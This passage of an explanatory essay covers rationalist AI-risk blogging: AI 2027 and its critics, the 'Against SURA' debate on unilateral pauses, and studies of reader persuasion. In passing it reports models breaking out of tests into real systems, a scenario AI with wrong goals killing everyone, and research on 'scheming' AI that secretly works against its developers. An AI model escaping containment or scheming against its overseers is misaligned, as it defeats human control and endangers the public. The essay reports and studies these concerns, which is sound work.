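Many of these writers get to know each other at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that also runs LessWrong. Since 2024 Lightcone has held LessOnline there, a summer festival for bloggers and their readers. In November 2025 it hosted Inkhaven, a month-long residency where about forty people had to publish a post every day or leave. Well-known bloggers came to advise them. That year Asterisk offered a less demanding programme, a fellowship for people who wanted to start blogging about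 AI.

These arrangements partly address the lack of training for new bloggers that worried people in 2015. They also mean that newcomers learn the craft from the people they might otherwise have challenged, in a building that belongs to the owners of the forum where they will post. Some of the same friendships also influence funding. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), Mowshowitz appeals for donations to Balsa Research, the policy group he founded, which mainly campaigns against an American shipping law and usually raises about $100,000 a year. He also advises wealthier donors through a service called Lightcone Commons, and wrote that November that people now trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". He may therefore influence whether the AI safety organisations he criticises in his newsletter get funded.

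## How does an argument pass from these blogs to a wider audience?

Arguments usually leave these blogs in stages. Someone gives an idea a memorable name or turns it into a story, other writers summarise it, critics respond on their own sites, and people with a different audience pick it up. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Alexander helped to write, went through these stages in roughly that order. In autumn 2026 the large audience came first, when a researcher's resignation reached millions of people overnight. Bloggers then spent nearly three months arguing about whether others should resign too.

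### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about where AI was heading, on LessWrong. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted training runs that cost $100 million, sweeping limits on chip exports, and models that reason in written steps. After leaving OpenAI he started a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to write a longer story with more help.

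Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Their first ending was bleak, so they wrote a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

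AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented company a few months ahead of its rivals. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by 2027 they do most of its research, so each model helps to build the next one faster. In one ending, the company races on despite signs that its AI has the wrong goals, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds an AI it can trust, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The scenario gives figures where possible, so that critics can later say exactly where it went wrong. For example, one of OpenBrain's models takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did. Its writers also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

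People remember a detailed story more easily than a general warning, but every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. If a plot has twenty turns, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole plot is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The scenario was presented as one of many possible futures, but readers can easily forget this because a concrete story feels more plausible than a vague one.

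### The launch and its audience

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, and its authors promoted it beyond its own website. Alexander introduced it to his blog's readers in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. Patel released an interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo, which was Alexander's first podcast. It ran for more than two and a half hours, and the segment on misalignment began after the two-hour mark. Someone who stopped after an hour would have heard much more about how fast AI might improve than about why that could be fatal.

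The New York Times covered the scenario the same day. Its technology columnist Kevin Roose took the authors seriously but also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who didn't think the forecast was based on scientific evidence. In May the vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario.

According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the scenario's page in the first few weeks, and video adaptations had millions of views. These figures are rough, and they come from a careers charity that is an ally of the authors and made one of the videos. A visit also doesn't mean that someone read the whole document, which is very long. Still, the audience was far larger than a LessWrong post was likely to reach.

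Many people took the title of AI 2027 as a deadline. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, and that its median dates (the ones with even odds of AGI coming earlier or later) were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive then, and the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Alexander had hinted at this in the subtitle of his launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people rarely repeat subtitles.

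### Criticism and revisions

The most thorough technical criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who took apart the calculations behind the dates. Part of the model concerned AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can reliably do. In one version, the horizon keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then:

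time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

With a first doubling of five months, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 100 months | 44 months |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 50 months |

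The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. If today's AI were a thousand times weaker, an ability that now lies ten doublings away would arrive only about eleven months later. Because the forecast barely depends on how good AI is today, measurements of today's AI can't support it much. Titotal complained that the forecast gave little justification for a curve that contributed so much to its early dates.

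Eli Lifland, a co-author, thanked titotal, accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others. He and his colleagues expected doublings to speed up because an AI that can manage a month-long project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one. That makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right figure. Titotal's critique therefore weakens the model more than it weakens the idea that AGI could come soon, which Lifland and his colleagues also held for other reasons.

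In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. By November 2026 its members had moved their dates earlier, to 2027. Forecasters should revise their predictions in light of new evidence, but most of the people who saw a video in 2025 probably never heard about these revisions.

### *AI 2040*

The group released its next scenario on 9 July 2026, this time without Alexander. In their launch post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each could wreck the other's AI computers in response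 to cheating. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's website for the scenario, calls this Plan A and compares it with Plans B, C, D and S. The group wrote the scenario as a story because it thinks most policy proposals fail when somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". The test can expose gaps that a list of recommendations would hide, though here the same people wrote the policy and decided what would go wrong with it.

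Kokotajlo also took the plan to people who work on law and policy, on a Lawfare podcast. The host joked that Kokotajlo must have enjoyed having the whole AI community probe his "policy ideas" in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* itself had said that it wasn't recommending anything.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". The public was already uneasy because the two companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development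 and ban superintelligence.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

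The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Unlike Coxon, he didn't resign, and bloggers discussed which of them had made the right decision.

### "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander thought too many rationalists were siding with Coxon. In "Against SURA" he named their position "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and divided it into three claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Each concerns people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. The first is that companies run by such people should stop even if they expect their rivals to continue. The second is that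 alignment-pilled employees should quit, whether they work on alignment or on making models more capable. The third is that countries should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

Alexander sorted the alternatives into two groups. Plan A covers every attempt at a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, and in its hopeful version the safety-minded companies build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and spend the lead on alignment. They release the resulting AI just before less careful rivals catch up. His argument, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

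1. Plan A is the best option and people should work for it, but it will probably fail.
2. Many of the futures that go well are therefore ones where Plan C succeeds.
3. Plan C needs people who understand alignment to be working at the leading companies.
4. Calls to quit and stop remove those people and slow those companies, leaving the race to everyone else.
5. People should therefore push for Plan A without wrecking Plan C.

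He added that SURA would hurt even the chances of Plan A. Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, took a similar view. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that in June the company had asked for a way to pause AI in an emergency but warned that one-sided slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers pressed on. This opinion is convenient for an AI company, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to think it false.

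Mowshowitz considers the second step Alexander's strongest point and accepts it. Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. If p is the chance of a global pause, a the chance of a good outcome with one, and c the chance of a good outcome under Plan C, then:

chance of a good future = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Suppose p is 20%, a is 90%, and calls to quit make Plan C one-tenth less likely to succeed. The last column gives the chance of a pause needed to make up for this.

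| Chance that Plan C works | Share of good futures that come through Plan C | Chance of a pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 29% |
| 10% | 31% | 21% |

Someone in the first row should oppose the calls unless the calls raise the chance of a pause by nine percentage points. For someone in the second row, one point is enough. Alexander is much closer to the first row, and Yudkowsky's institute would consider even the second too hopeful. That difference alone could make them disagree about whether Coxon's colleagues should follow him.

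### Whether resignations help

Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He agreed that if everyone carried out SURA, it would damage Plan C, but he doubted that anyone could infer from this what one more resignation would do. Losing one researcher barely affects a company, but the public may notice the warning. He expected reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, and he thought it plainly wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone.

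Coxon is his best evidence, since few bloggers have ever reached 100 million people. But earlier resignations over safety at both companies attracted far less attention, so the average resignation must achieve much less. Coxon also worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, so his departure took nothing directly from the alignment research that Alexander wanted to protect. Hubinger's departure would have taken directly from that research, and he raised awareness without leaving.

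Mowshowitz is right about individual cases, but Alexander was criticising a general rule. A rule that all worried employees should quit would affect everyone who believed it, and those are exactly the people Plan C needs. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to staff who make models more capable.

### Pausing on conditions

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected the next day that few people needed to defend anything so extreme. Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted this deep into his post. In Irving's version, one leading company stops its big training runs and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if no other company follows. The company can define the pause in terms of its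 own teams and projects, without waiting for the whole industry to agree on a definition.

The charge was somewhat ironic, because Alexander had written an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, mocking an opponent who treated every proposal for a joint pause as if it were unilateral.

Irving's reply to "Against SURA" is the most effective, because a company that can resume work after a pause risks only part of its lead. He also answers the suggestion that companies should merely promise to pause if others do, pointing out that they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the rivals have followed and when to resume. A fixed end date would help, but a rival that knew the date could wait for the pause to end.

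By then Anthropic had decided on a small pause of its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's statement of late November that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies carried on at full speed, a six-week delay would shorten a lead of that length by 12% to 23%. The delay shows that a company can briefly stop part of its work without collapsing. It doesn't test Irving's main idea, because Amodei didn't make the delay depend on what rivals did.

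Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants much more. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

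Lifland's estimate is also a serious problem for Plan C. A company can spend only as much time on alignment as its lead allows, and Amodei measures those leads in months. Alexander would have to answer, as he argued in June, that millions of AI researchers could fit decades of work into those months. If they can't, a safety-minded company could win the race without having enough time to finish its alignment work.

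Some people worry that a pause would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) found this worry hard to understand and compared it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

### Buterin, Alexander and Pace

The argument reached the cryptocurrency world on 28 November through Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network, who had counted Alexander among his five greatest heroes since he was a teenager. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) used one of Alexander's own essays against him. "Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons" distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Buterin thought racing to build AI was plainly symmetric, because every company that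 believes it is the good one can give the same reason for racing, and so they all race.

He blamed a change in Bay Area culture from what he called "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He thought Alexander's plan amounted to the same thing as the cruder demands for American dominance he saw on X. That comparison goes too far if the safety-minded companies would stop at the critical moment. But Plan C depends on rivals trusting each other enough to pause together, and distrust between rivals is also the main reason to expect Plan A to fail.

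*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of Alexander's answer on X. Alexander repeated that his first choice was a pause involving every government, and his second was a pause among the safest companies. He accepted that both might fail, but denied that the better side should then surrender. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm alone. He dislikes both American parties but votes for the Democrats, and he stays on Twitter although he hates it.

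On 3 December Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels' plot, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace pointed out that most of Alexander's examples leave out the risk that a careful AI company could cause the disaster it hopes to prevent. Ukraine's army, for instance, doesn't threaten to kill all Ukrainians by accident. The objection applies least to the nuclear example, because even a peaceful country's weapons can go off by mistake. Pace's own story also has a weakness, because its government has already beaten the cartels, whereas Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the other side. In his last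 comparison, which avoids this problem, Pace asks whether an employee should stay at a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are nicer and slightly more careful than its rival's.

### What gets lost on the way

The name "SURA" made it easier to argue about stopping, but it grouped together beliefs that people can hold separately. Someone may think that Coxon was right to quit and still oppose an American ban that China ignores. Alexander also reduced the five plans of *AI 2040* to two. Lifland's fallback of continuing slowly, just ahead of China, was Plan B in the original, but Alexander merged it into Plan C with the full-speed race.

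Summaries tend to leave out an argument's qualifications. Alexander joked in his launch post for *AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "got it all right", and took it back in the next sentence. He then listed mistakes, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came, but the joke is easier to repeat than the list. Stanciuc took care to report Coxon accurately and quoted Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment, but a few lines later she described the company as not on a path to a solution at all. Fortune's headline put Coxon at "the lab" for three years, though he had split that time between two labs.

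Replies spread across several sites are hard to follow in order. Mowshowitz answered on Substack, Irving on LessWrong, Buterin on his own website and Alexander on X, where a reader of Buterin's essay might never look. Mowshowitz mostly avoided quoting "Against SURA" because he assumed his readers had seen it. He tried to state its case as Alexander would, but anyone who hadn't read the original was learning it from an opponent. Herd and cousin_it (2026) avoided some of these problems in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* by exchanging statements in private, revising them until neither wanted to change anything more, and publishing both on one page. Their positions moved much closer together, but the process took so long that Alexander's post came out first and got the attention.

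The largest audiences mostly receive a conclusion and the name of somebody who believes it. Commenting publicly on Coxon, Sanders said that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity. This testimony is striking, but it doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous, so a listener persuaded by it has no answer when another insider says there is nothing to fear. That doubt was already common in the hostile coverage of autumn 2026, which Alexander tried to rebut. Politicians who hear the warning also don't necessarily draw the same lesson from it. Sanders wanted to stop, while Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, told Douthat that he didn't know whether America could pause, because China might not.

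## How much have these outlets changed what readers believe or do?

A long essay about AI risk can make readers somewhat more worried, and much of the increase lasts at least a month. The best evidence for this is an experiment Scott Alexander ran on his own readers. The evidence that these outlets have changed people's careers, or decisions inside AI companies, is much weaker. It consists mostly of people's own accounts and overlaps between what they read and what they think.

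### Alexander's experiment on his readers

In 2016 Alexander asked more than three thousand readers of Slate Star Codex to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He explained in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that the last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they got. That digit is unrelated to opinions about AI, so the groups should have started out similar. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous: Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution", a draft of Alexander's own "Superintelligence FAQ", and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, asked whether people live in a computer simulation and served as the control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70% finished it.

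Average concern rose by 0.5 points, about one-eighteenth of the scale's range. People who had read about AI were significantly more concerned than the control group, but the four AI essays had about the same effect. A month later, concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, though readers of every AI essay were still more concerned than the control group.

The 0.5 points compare answers before and after reading, and some of that rise had nothing to do with the arguments. A commenter called PedroS used Alexander's published data to count how many readers of each essay had moved in each direction:

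| Essay | Moved up | No change | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

Half the control group became more persuaded of AI risk after reading an essay that didn't argue for it. About 63% of those who read the AI essays became more persuaded, so the arguments account for the shift in roughly 13 of every hundred readers. This is only a rough guide, because PedroS didn't say exactly which answers he compared.

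Politeness may explain part of even those 13. Another commenter pointed out that most people could tell whether their essay was meant to convince them, and might have given a blogger they loved the answer he seemed to want. Alexander had tried to reduce this problem by asking only half the sample for a rating beforehand, so that the others had no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out politeness, because a reader can round up without remembering an earlier answer. Some members of the control group also realised which group they were in, and one repeated his first answers.

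Because it hardly mattered which essay people read, a third commenter thought the essays had worked only by bringing AI risk to mind. That is possible, but all four made much the same case, so they might have done equally well because the case was convincing. The difference persisted a month later, which fits persuasion slightly better than a passing reminder. However, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second, and the follow-up would exaggerate the effect if unconvinced readers of the AI essays were especially likely to drop out.

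Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. On the same scale, readers' average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their rating of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. But four people gave the highest possible ratings to human-level AI arriving within the century, turning hostile and winning, and rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Some of them may have expected other people to deal with the problem.

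An average also doesn't show how the change was spread among readers. An average rise of 0.5 points across a hundred readers could mean that fifty people moved by one point each, or that ten moved by five. People who moved by five points would be much more likely to change jobs or give money. Alexander mentioned that some readers had moved by three points or more, but he didn't follow up on what they did.

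### Tests on strangers and on a Harvard audience

Alexander's participants already liked his blog, and 60% of them knew the AI risk debate fairly well. In a newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with no such connection through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them packets of articles. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' perceptions of AI, and found that it made little or no difference.

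To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. One passage compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Of the hundred people in this group, 97 passed a reading test, and their views shifted substantially between surveys taken before and after the reading. The surveys covered topics such as whether people might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

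These participants were more like someone who comes across a single alarming article than a regular reader of Astral Codex Ten. They were paid $16.50 to finish the task and had to prove they had understood the text, whereas a blog reader can close the page. They also answered straight after reading, and Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure over a long time might work differently. The experiment therefore supports Alexander's basic finding with a less devoted audience, but it can't show the effect of reading the same writer for years.

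The third test had no control group. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

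The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds dramatic. But people chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
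| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from just two people. The rest of the pattern makes sense, because someone who has heard an argument many times learns little from hearing it again. In 2016 Alexander's less informed readers also moved a little more than average, by 0.8 points, though he didn't think the difference meant much.

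Soares was reporting on the success of his own talk, so he had an obvious interest in the result, and his audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The starting figure is at least as revealing as the change, because the people who came to hear him were already ten times as pessimistic as the AI researchers who gave a median of 5% when Grace and colleagues asked them a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question assumed that nobody would restrain the companies, which probably widened the gap.

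### How people found the movement

Surveys can show how people first heard of a movement, though they can't measure persuasion this directly. In the 2017 survey of effective altruists, Slate Star Codex was the fourth most common way of first hearing about the movement, behind personal contacts, LessWrong and a catch-all category of other books, articles and blog posts. It would be fifth if "Other" counted as a source.

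The ranking is shaky because Alexander helped distribute the survey. In *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA*, Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford warn that the survey may have oversampled his readers. They also looked separately at 406 respondents who had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017 and belonged to its Facebook group. Slate Star Codex wasn't among these respondents' top five sources, which included a TED talk. It also wasn't among the top five things that newcomers said had drawn them further in, a list headed by GiveWell.

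The 2024 round gives an idea of how large this bias can be. That year, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten, up from 4.4% two years earlier. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through the blog lowers the 2024 figure to 4.6%. The true share is probably between 4.6% and 8.4%, since the exclusion also removes some people the blog did bring in. The blog was an important factor in getting involved for 25.4% of respondents, or 16.8% after the same adjustment.

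Alexander's blog seems better at introducing people than at making them active. It was the first source for 11.9% of the less engaged respondents but only 5.4% of the highly engaged, who had more often come through a friend or a local group. Many of the people it recruited may have joined to help the world's poor, so even an exact count of them wouldn't show how many worry about AI.

LessWrong's own surveys show a similar flow. In 2024, about 17% of respondents had found the forum through one of Alexander's blogs, up from 12% in 2016. About 22% had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished it. Among people who had arrived within the past year, nine came through the blogs and eight through *Methods of Rationality*. Both routes are still important, but with only 279 respondents in all, the survey is too small to show which brings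 in more newcomers.

### What readers say they did

The clearest report of changed behaviour concerns voting rather than AI. Astral Codex Ten had offered voter guides for some American cities. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), about half of the American voters who had a guide for their city said it had changed their vote, while 30% were unconvinced and 20% hadn't known about it. Among those who knew of the guide, more than 60% reported changing a vote, and Alexander put the total at about 500 votes.

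These accounts are self-reported, and nobody compared them with how similar voters voted without a guide. Still, they suggest that readers will act on the blog's advice when doing so is easy. A voter who has never heard of the candidates for a local office has little reason not to follow a trusted recommendation. Leaving a well-paid job because of AI risk is a much bigger sacrifice, so readers who take advice about a city council election may ignore advice about their careers.

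The same survey shows why the comments under a post are a poor guide to its effects. Alexander had the impression that his commenters wanted ever harsher punishments for crime, but when he asked his whole readership, 86% wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Commenters who say an essay on AI convinced or disgusted them may be just as unrepresentative of its readers.

### Readers inside the AI companies

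Sam Altman's praise for Slate Star Codex shows that the head of a frontier lab knew and liked the blog. Emails that OpenAI published in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, give a more specific example. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", which argued that publishing the technology could help careless or malicious people build dangerous AI. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, summarised the essay's argument and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed.

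The founders' emails are unusually good evidence because they were written at the time and for each other. The founders had understood the argument and were using it to discuss policy. That doesn't prove the essay made OpenAI secretive. Sutskever added that sharing research was useful for recruiting in the meantime. A company with valuable technology also has commercial reasons to stop giving it away, so OpenAI might well have made the same choice if nobody had sent the link.

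Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with a large influence, though not the one Yudkowsky wanted. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim is plausible, because a reader can accept the argument that AI could soon become enormously powerful, reject the claims about faulty goals, and want to build it.

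There is little evidence about ordinary staff. In LessWrong's *Open Thread Summer 2025* (2025), where newcomers introduce themselves, a research engineer at Google says they had long read the forum and its effective altruist counterpart without posting. Another long-time silent reader was studying how to detect deception in language models. Neither introduction shows that the forum caused the writer's interest, and people who read the same posts without becoming interested have no reason to introduce themselves.

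Follower lists on X are even weaker evidence of influence, because following takes one click and people follow writers they find useful, funny or infuriating. Even careful readers who admire a writer can disagree with him, as Steven Pinker and Vitalik Buterin have with Alexander about AI.

### How self-selection can look like persuasion

Readers of these blogs are more worried about AI than other people are, but this may be partly because people who are already worried choose to read them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programmers are already worried about AI. A newsletter about AI risk attracts 30% of the worried programmers and 5% of the rest, which gives it 100 subscribers. Over the next year, half of the unworried subscribers get bored and leave, while all the worried ones stay. Worried programmers then make up 75% of subscribers, compared with 20% of the original group, even if the newsletter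 has changed no one's mind.

| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-subscribers at the start | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Subscribers at the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Subscribers a year later | 60 | 20 | 75% |

Nobody in this example changed their mind, but a survey of these programmers would show that subscribers were nearly four times as likely to be worried as everyone else, and that the share of subscribers who were worried had risen by 15 percentage points in a year. The newsletter would therefore look very persuasive.

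Following the same people over time would solve part of this problem, but AI itself has also changed. Someone who read Alexander's FAQ in 2016 and became worried in 2023 had seen ChatGPT by then, and may sincerely credit the FAQ, ChatGPT or both. The FAQ might have told them what to look out for, in which case it had no visible effect until the technology improved.

Many people also reach the same worry without the rationalists' arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the rationalists' main reason for expecting machines to seek power, so at least 57% agreed without having heard of the term. Some of them may have met the idea under another name, but few could have been regular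 readers of LessWrong, where the term is common.

Some biases understate the blogs' influence. A programmer who has never opened Astral Codex Ten may have picked up its arguments from a colleague or newspaper columnist who reads it, so comparing readers with non-readers would miss part of its effect. A fairer test would be to invite a random half of a large group of technology workers to subscribe to one of these newsletters, then survey the whole group a year later, including those who never opened it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

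## What do critics say about these outlets, and how do the writers answer?

Critics complain that rationalist writing is too long and ignores existing scholarship, that its writers form a closed circle, and that fear of AI is a religion and leads to authoritarian policies. The complaint about the closed circle is the most damaging because it weakens evidence the writers rely on. The complaint about religion is popular but much weaker.

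Many of these criticisms mistake a fact about the person making an argument for a fault in the argument. Alexander and Pinker quarrelled partly over this. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker wrote that the accusation puzzled him, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. So they at least agree on the principle. A fact about a writer may be a good reason to check his claims more carefully, but it can't show that they are false.

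### Length, jargon and missing scholarship

In "Rat Traps", Han describes discovering rationalist blogs in 2015, enjoying them, and slowly getting bored. In Han's view, lesser writers copied the best writers' habits, such as opening with an "epistemic status", until they became clichés. Han suggests selling a bingo card of the jargon, including "updating", "ugh field" and "Bayesian".

Han mainly cites Yudkowsky's two newest posts at the time. In one, Yudkowsky doubts that a universal basic income would end poverty. He argues from an invented country called Anoxistan and, in Han's view, doesn't seriously engage with the research on basic income. The other post is about 7,700 words long, twice the length of "Rat Traps". In the top comment, a reader picked out one paragraph that summarised most of the post and doubted that the rest justified the length.

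The missing research is a fault in the argument, since a writer who ignores it may repeat a mistake others have already corrected, while length and jargon only make an argument harder to read. But two posts by one author are a small sample, and the complaint fits Alexander less well because he usually reads the studies. Han partly agrees, crediting the early success of Slate Star Codex to its style and calling the best rationalists "highly serviceable retailers of knowledge".

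Han also thinks style affects what people believe. Readers stop noticing a truth they have heard too often in the same words, and they resist people who don't speak their dialect. In Alexander's 2016 experiment, Urban's illustrated series and Alexander's FAQ had about the same effect, but most of the readers already spoke the rationalist dialect. A better test would give strangers the same argument in rationalist jargon and in plain English. To test the complaint about scholarship, economists could take a random sample of posts on economics, list the relevant studies each one missed, and do the same for newspaper columns.

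### A closed circle

Han noticed that rationalist bloggers mostly cite each other and the same few favourite books, such as *Seeing Like a State*. Eight days after Coxon resigned, the software engineer Ian Duncan made a broader version of this complaint in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026). He describes the rationalists as a social scene rather than a secret society, and says its former members now staff the AI labs, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. When several of these people warn the public, their warnings may seem independent even though they learned the argument in the same place.

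Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. It quotes researchers who worry that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly works against its developers. They compare this research to studies of ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it.

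A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose n writers are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between any two writers' errors. If r is 0 their mistakes are unrelated, and if r is 1 they all make the same ones. Their average opinion is then worth as much as this number of independent opinions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 writers are worth | 100 writers are worth |
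|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
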